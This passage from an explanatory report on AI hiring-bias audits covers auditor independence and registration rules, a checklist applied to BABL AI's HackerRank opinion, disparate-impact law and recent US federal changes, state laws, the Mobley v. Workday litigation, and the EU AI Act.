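In the HackerRank opinions, BABL AI acknowledges that no generally accepted standards exist for auditing algorithms and relies on standards from financial auditing and from ForHumanity, a body that certifies AI auditors. Independence rules are easier to borrow. Brundage and colleagues recommend public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to the auditee, waiting periods before staff move between auditor and auditee, and a ban on lead auditors owning shares in the company they audit.

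California has made some rules of this kind compulsory. CIO Dive reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. One requires the state to open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must sign a statement that they followed the law's requirements, and may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but the summary of the final law mentions only the ban during the audit. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register.

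The other law lets the state designate organisations that have shown expertise, independence and documented methods, but no company has to hire one. Kalkar and colleagues complain that most new US rules on independent evaluation focus on the developers of the most powerful models and on catastrophic risks. Illinois, for example, will require annual audits from 2028, but only of large frontier developers.

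A register makes misconduct easier to punish but doesn't ensure that auditors are competent. Raji and colleagues favour training and accreditation. They cite a study in which food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made their inspections more accurate and consistent.

Researchers who audit a company without its consent have less protection. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying its advertising, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. Goodman and Trehu cite one victory, *Sandvig v. Barr*, where a US federal judge ruled that merely breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the main anti-hacking law. But a company can still sue researchers or block their accounts.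 *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes the same risks and repeats calls for a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith.

### The case for audits

Supporters of audits can reply that financial auditing was once just as weak. When England first required company audits in the mid-19th century, auditors had no organised profession, uniform standards or agreed training. Independent audits became an established part of US financial markets only in the 1930s, after the stock market crash, and the rules became stricter after Enron. On this view, AI auditors need time, practice and better laws, and they can't improve if nobody hires them until they are perfect.

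They can also defend the narrowness of a criterion audit, because an auditor can verify that a company used the right formula and has someone in charge of the risk, which is impossible for a general claim of fairness. Raji and colleagues, who criticize many existing audits, also recommend asking a precise question, such as whether an advertising platform violates a particular section of housing law. BABL AI publishes its criteria and its clients' results, which lets outsiders check its work and is the only reason the errors in HackerRank's tables are visible.

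The Netherlands Court of Audit reported in 2022 that six of the nine government algorithms it examined had failed against a published framework. This is good evidence that audits can be more than a formality, but it also supports the critics' view of independence, since the Dutch agencies did not choose their auditor.

### A checklist for the report

The left column of this checklist draws on what Lam et al. and Kalkar et al. recommend including in a report, with items added for the problems above. The right column applies those items to the published opinion on HackerRank's plagiarism detector.

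| A usable report states | In the HackerRank opinion |
|---|---|
| The system, version and settings, and the use that the opinion covers | Describes the system and its use, but gives no version number |
| The dates of the data, the tests and the opinion, and what would make the opinion out of date | Dates only; the newest data were 17 months old |
| Who chose the data and who ran the tests | HackerRank ran the tests and supplied the data |
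| How the company determined each person's group, and how many people it could not classify | Estimates from names; race unknown for 1,053 candidates |
| Which result counts as favourable, and why | "Not being flagged", without a published reason |
| Counts, rates, ratios and margins of error for each group | No margins of error, and counts that conflict |
| The criteria and thresholds, and whether the auditor fixed them before seeing the results | Full criteria, but not when BABL AI fixed them |
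| The level of assurance and the work behind it | Reasonable assurance, with five procedures |
| Who chose and paid the auditor, what else the auditor sells to the company, and who could stop publication | A statement that the fee did not affect the decision, but no details of other services or publication rights |
| What the auditor could not examine or did not decide | Nine untested characteristics, and whether the law applies |
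| Faults the auditor found, the company's response and the results of any re-test | None listed |
| The conclusion in one sentence, including the exact claim it supports | Present in the auditor's letter, but shortened to "PASS" in the table of conclusions |

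## What follows in law from an audit result

An auditor's opinion has no fixed legal effect in the United States. A court treats the audit's figures as evidence, and how much they prove depends on what the plaintiff has to show.

### The three steps of a disparate-impact claim

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against job discrimination. A disparate-impact claim under it has three steps (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The plaintiff first shows that a specific practice causes a significant statistical disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate business purpose or, in the statute's words, that it is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt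 a less discriminatory alternative.

In the earlier decision records, the finance job's impact ratio of 0.60, with a z of 6.3, is strong evidence for the first step. The plaintiff also has to tie the gap to the tool rather than to the recruiters who used it, so an auditor should report the tool's recommendations separately from the final decisions.

At the second step, the employer could cite the results of its work test. Of the applicants the tool recommended, 75 percent passed, compared with an estimated 25 percent of those it rejected. The tool therefore predicts performance on the test, but the employer would still have to show that the test resembles the job.

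At the third step, the plaintiff could propose giving the work test to all 1,000 applicants. By the same rough estimates, 285 of the 600 in group A and 174 of the 400 in group B would pass, so group B's pass rate would be 0.92 times group A's. The employer could reply that testing everyone costs too much, and the case might then depend on the price of a work test.

| Step | Who has to prove it | Useful audit evidence | Audit level |
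|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity | Plaintiff | Selection rates for the job in question, with a significance test | 1, or 2 if the vendor's totals combine several jobs |
| Business justification | Employer | Scores compared with later performance; the reasons for choosing the target | 2 for performance, 4 for the target |
| Less discriminatory alternative | Plaintiff | Performance and disparity of other models or rules on the same applicants | 2 for a different cut-off, 4 for a different model |

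Altered-input tests (Level 3) fit this scheme less well. An employer would struggle to justify penalizing applicants for their names, but the first step requires a disparity among real applicants, which these tests don't measure.

Age claims are harder to win. Under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, an employer can defend a practice by showing that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age, and the employer doesn't have to rebut a proposed alternative practice.

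### Why 0.8 settles nothing

Title VII contains no numerical threshold, so an employer whose ratio is above 0.8 can still lose. It also can't rely on a good ratio at the end of the process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54 percent of Black candidates and 80 percent of white candidates passed a written test for promotion, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23 percent of the Black candidates and 13.5 percent of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that this final result was no defence against a claim by the Black candidates who had failed the test. A vendor's pooled ratio of 1.00 would probably not defeat a claim about the finance job alone either.

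A ratio below 0.8 does not prove a violation. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), 64 percent of white candidates and 37.5 percent of Black candidates passed an exam for fire captains in New Haven, a ratio of 0.59. The Court called such figures only a threshold showing. The city could be liable only if the exam was not job-related or the city had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller disparity.

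### Federal enforcement since 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to eliminate or reduce their use of disparate-impact theories. According to the law firm Maynard Nexsen, the EEOC has also taken down its May 2023 guidance on AI, which warned employers that they could be liable for the unequal effects of hiring tools. The order doesn't affect private lawsuits, as another firm, Fisher Phillips, points out, and it may prompt state agencies to bring more cases.

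The practical loss is smaller than it sounds. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that even before the order, the EEOC had never itself sued over an employer's use of AI. The 2023 settlement over automatic rejection of older applicants concerned an age limit that somebody had programmed into the software. The agency had, however, filed a brief supporting Derek Mobley in his suit against Workday.

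#### The Justice Department's opinion

On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's 1978 guidelines on employee selection are unconstitutional. The office argued that the guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, make employers liable for unequal effects regardless of likely intent, and so pressure them to make decisions by race. It called the EEOC's approach a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate". The office reads the law as forbidding only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

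Knappenberger lists three corrections the office proposed, which would make every step harder for a plaintiff:

- Plaintiffs would have to show that the challenged practice itself caused the disparity, not other practices or outside factors.
- Employers would have to show only that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.
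- Any alternative would have to serve the employer's purpose equally well.

Under these rules the finance employer would probably win at the second step, because its tool does predict results on the work test. A search for alternatives would also be less useful in court. A model that gives up a little accuracy to halve the disparity could qualify as "substantially equally valid" under the 1978 guidelines, but it may not qualify as "equally effective."

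The office has a point about pressure on employers, because a company that fears the consequences of a ratio of 0.79 has a reason to adjust its decisions by race, which Title VII also forbids. But Congress wrote the employer's burden of proof into the statute in 1991, two years after the Supreme Court weakened it in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*. An opinion from the Justice Department can't repeal that text, and courts don't have to follow it. A test based on intent also fits software badly, because a model built from a pymetrics game about risk can reject more Black applicants even if nobody at pymetrics wanted the game to act as a proxy for race.

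In October 2026, Law360 reported that the White House was reviewing an EEOC proposal to withdraw the guidelines. Withdrawal would remove the four-fifths rule from the EEOC's regulations, along with the instruction to keep adverse-impact figures for each job. It would not change Title VII or New York City's audit rule, which contains its own formula for the impact ratio. The EEOC also voted that month to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

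#### The end of demographic reports

The EEOC voted 2–1 on December 8, 2026 to stop requiring annual demographic reports from employers, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees, and federal contractors with at least 50, had reported their workers' sex, race and ethnicity in ten broad job categories on the EEO-1 form. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) describes the July proposal, in which the agency called the data unnecessary for enforcement and a substantial burden.

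Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, argues that companies have misused demographic data to hire and promote by race and sex, and that the agency can still subpoena figures when it investigates. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, voted against ending the data collection. "Erasing data won't erase discrimination," she said. "It will make it harder to prove." *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that the EEOC receives more than 88,000 complaints a year and has used the demographic reports to set priorities. Subpoenas would not fully replace those reports, because the agency has to choose whom to investigate before it can subpoena anyone.

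Bias auditors lose little directly, because the form counted employees, not applicants, so nobody could calculate a selection rate from it. The indirect effect could be larger, since a company that no longer has to report its workers' race has one less reason to ask anyone their race.

### State laws

California, Illinois and Colorado have all passed rules that cover discrimination by automated systems, but none requires the kind of independent bias audit that New York City does.

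The California Civil Rights Council's regulations on automated decision systems in employment took effect on October 1, 2025. They don't require anti-bias testing, but they make evidence of it, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim and to any defence. The testing's quality, efficacy, recency and scope are also relevant, as are its results and what the employer did about them. On these criteria, an opinion based on 17-month-old data and race estimated from names, like the one on HackerRank's plagiarism detector, should carry less weight than a fresh test on an employer's own applicants. An employer that measured a ratio of 0.60 and did nothing could have its own audit used against it. The regulations also require employers to keep data from these systems for four years, which gives a later auditor records to work with.

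Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect on January 1, 2026. An employer now breaks the law if its use of AI in decisions such as hiring or promotion has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or if it uses ZIP codes as a proxy for one. It must also tell workers that it uses AI for these purposes. The amendments don't require an audit or give employers any credit for conducting one. But liability depends on effects, so an employer that never measures them can't know whether it complies.

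Colorado's AI Act, passed in May 2024, covers "consequential" decisions in fields such as employment, lending, housing and healthcare. As the act stood in spring 2026, organisations using high-risk systems had to complete regular impact assessments, and organisations that met the act's requirements were legally presumed to have taken reasonable care. The act did not require independent audits, which campaign groups had asked for. An organisation that learned its system had caused discrimination had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general, and a violation could cost up to $20,000.

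Colorado lawmakers postponed the start of the state's act from February 1 to June 30, 2026. In a December 2025 executive order, the president objected that the act might force AI models to produce false results, and the AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to block it. Anyone who plans to rely on the presumption should check the act's current text and start date.

| Law | Required testing | What testing earns |
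|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | A yearly independent bias audit | Permission to use the tool, but no protection against discrimination claims |
| California's employment regulations | None | Evidence for a defence, if the testing was good and the employer acted on it |
| Illinois's 2026 amendments | None | Nothing specific |
| Colorado's AI Act, as of spring 2026 | Impact assessments, with no outside auditor | Part of the basis for a presumption of reasonable care |

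### Mobley v. Workday

Each of these laws either was written mainly for employers or leaves open how far a software vendor shares their liability. The leading case on that question is Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday over his repeated job rejections. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that Mobley, who is over 40 and has a disability, says the rejections often came within minutes. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology considers only job qualifications.

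#### What the court has decided

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to argue that Workday acts as an "agent" of the employers. She found it plausible that the employers had handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to the law firm Akin. Mobley's surviving claims were for disparate impact by race, age and disability, so statistics matter more than motives for them.

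In May 2025 the court provisionally let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the court found that Mobley had sufficiently alleged a single policy of using Workday's AI recommendations to score, sort, rank or screen people.

Workday then argued that federal age law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Judge Lin rejected this on March 6, 2026. Bussing thinks the argument was never strong, writing in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that courts had accepted such claims for years and that a hiring policy no one could challenge would defeat the purpose of discrimination law. In July the judge also refused to let Workday take the question straight to the appeals court.

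The ruling with the most direct consequences for vendors came on June 22, 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that claims under California's anti-discrimination law can proceed even for applicants who live and seek work in other states, because the plaintiffs say Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Under that law, a vendor acting for an employer is liable for its own conduct, and the plaintiffs don't have to prove first that the employer broke the law.

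The same ruling revived a disability claim based on proxies. One plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, had lost this claim in March because her complaint didn't explain how software could detect her conditions. In her amended complaint, she alleges that the tools can pick up signs such as medical leave or patterns consistent with treatment and recovery. Rejecting applicants for employment gaps could therefore raise a disability claim as well as a sex discrimination claim, and New York City's audits cover sex but not disability.

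#### What remains open

No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. At this stage a judge decides only whether the claims would be valid if the allegations were true. No one has yet proved that Workday acts as an agent, that its tools caused a disparity, or that they are job-related.

The size of the case is also in dispute. According to court filings, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through Workday's software. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It says that two companies built the three features at issue and trained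 them on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. The hearing on class status will be in March 2027, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

Workday's argument about configuration is serious, because settings can change which group a tool favours. Its success would also be awkward for the industry, because a vendor that had argued in court that its customers' systems are too different to judge together would struggle to assure those customers that one pooled audit covers them all.

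#### Who can see the evidence

Audit evidence can be hard to get even through a court, as a ruling of May 29, 2026 shows. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, report that the plaintiffs asked for Workday's bias tests and for the records of people who had applied for jobs with its customers, but got neither.

The magistrate judge held that attorney-client privilege protected the tests. Workday had said that its lawyers selected the data, that the purpose was legal advice and not business, and that it had not given the data to any regulator. Workday says publicly in a fact sheet that it tests for bias, but the judge decided that mentioning the tests did not waive the privilege. A vendor can therefore advertise that it tests its products while keeping the results secret.

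The applicants' records belonged to Workday's customers, and the judge found that Workday had no right to demand them. Some customers had meanwhile told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the records. Employers can avoid this problem by specifying in their vendor contracts who holds the decision records and who must give them to an auditor.

The plaintiffs did obtain Workday's own EEO-1 reports. Workday uses the same tools to hire its staff, so the judge thought the reports could show what the company knew about possible disparities. If the EEOC's December vote stands, other companies will not produce such reports in future.

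### The position in the European Union

The EU's AI Act treats some AI systems as high-risk, including those used for hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. Providers of these systems must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The act sets no metric or threshold for bias and doesn't require providers to publish selection rates.

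For these uses, providers assess their own compliance. The act calls for an outside assessor mainly for biometric systems, such as face recognition, when the provider has not fully applied the EU's technical standards. A hiring vendor could therefore meet the act's requirements without anyone outside the company testing its system for bias. Public bodies that use high-risk systems, and companies that use them for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use.

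The 2026 amendments moved the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools. For AI built into regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028.

EU discrimination law already forbids a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to prove that there was none. Even simple counts by group can help establish those facts, as they did in the case of the Dutch childcare benefit algorithm.

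### The employer's dilemma

Bussing concedes that "the problem with looking is that you may also find problems", but advises employers to audit anyway because finding a problem early is cheaper than a lawsuit. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) gives similar advice because disparate-impact cases rest on statistics and don't require proof of intent.

That reasoning is sound under the law as courts have applied it. Ignorance is no defence to a disparate-impact claim, and a plaintiff's expert can calculate the ratios later from the employer's own records. The Justice Department's reading would weaken the case for measuring selection rates, because if liability depended on likely intent, an employer that had never measured them would be in a better position than one that had and kept using the system.

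Some employers try to escape the dilemma by having their lawyers commission a private audit first. This looks safer after the Workday ruling, although that was one magistrate judge's decision on one company's facts. But an employer can't rely on a test in court while keeping it secret. In California, it would have to reveal the results and what it did about them to benefit from its testing. An employer could run a private audit, fix the faults and then commission a second audit for publication. Applicants would benefit from the fixes, but the public would see only the good result.

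Repairs can also create legal risk. In *Ricci*, New Haven threw out its exam results because it feared a lawsuit by Black candidates. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued instead, and won. The Supreme Court held that an employer may not discard results because of race unless it has a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The low ratio alone did not meet that standard. The Court also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to be fair to everyone.

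| Response to a disparity | Legal position in the United States |
|---|---|
| Remove an input that doesn't predict performance, or choose a better target | Safest, because the same rule applies to every applicant |
| Compare several models and use the one with the smallest gap | Each applicant still faces one rule, but a rejected applicant could argue that race decided which rule; the courts have not settled this |
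| Discard results after people have been scored | Lawful only with strong evidence that keeping them would break the law |
| Lower the cut-off for one group | Title VII forbids it for race and sex |

The timing of an audit matters as much as its method. An employer that audits a screen before using it can change the design before any applicant has been scored. If it waits until 1,000 people have applied for the finance job, any correction will raise some applicants and lower others, and those it lowers may sue. To defend an early change, the employer should record why the new version is at least as good at finding capable staff. A business reason that applies to every applicant is easier to defend than a target ratio.
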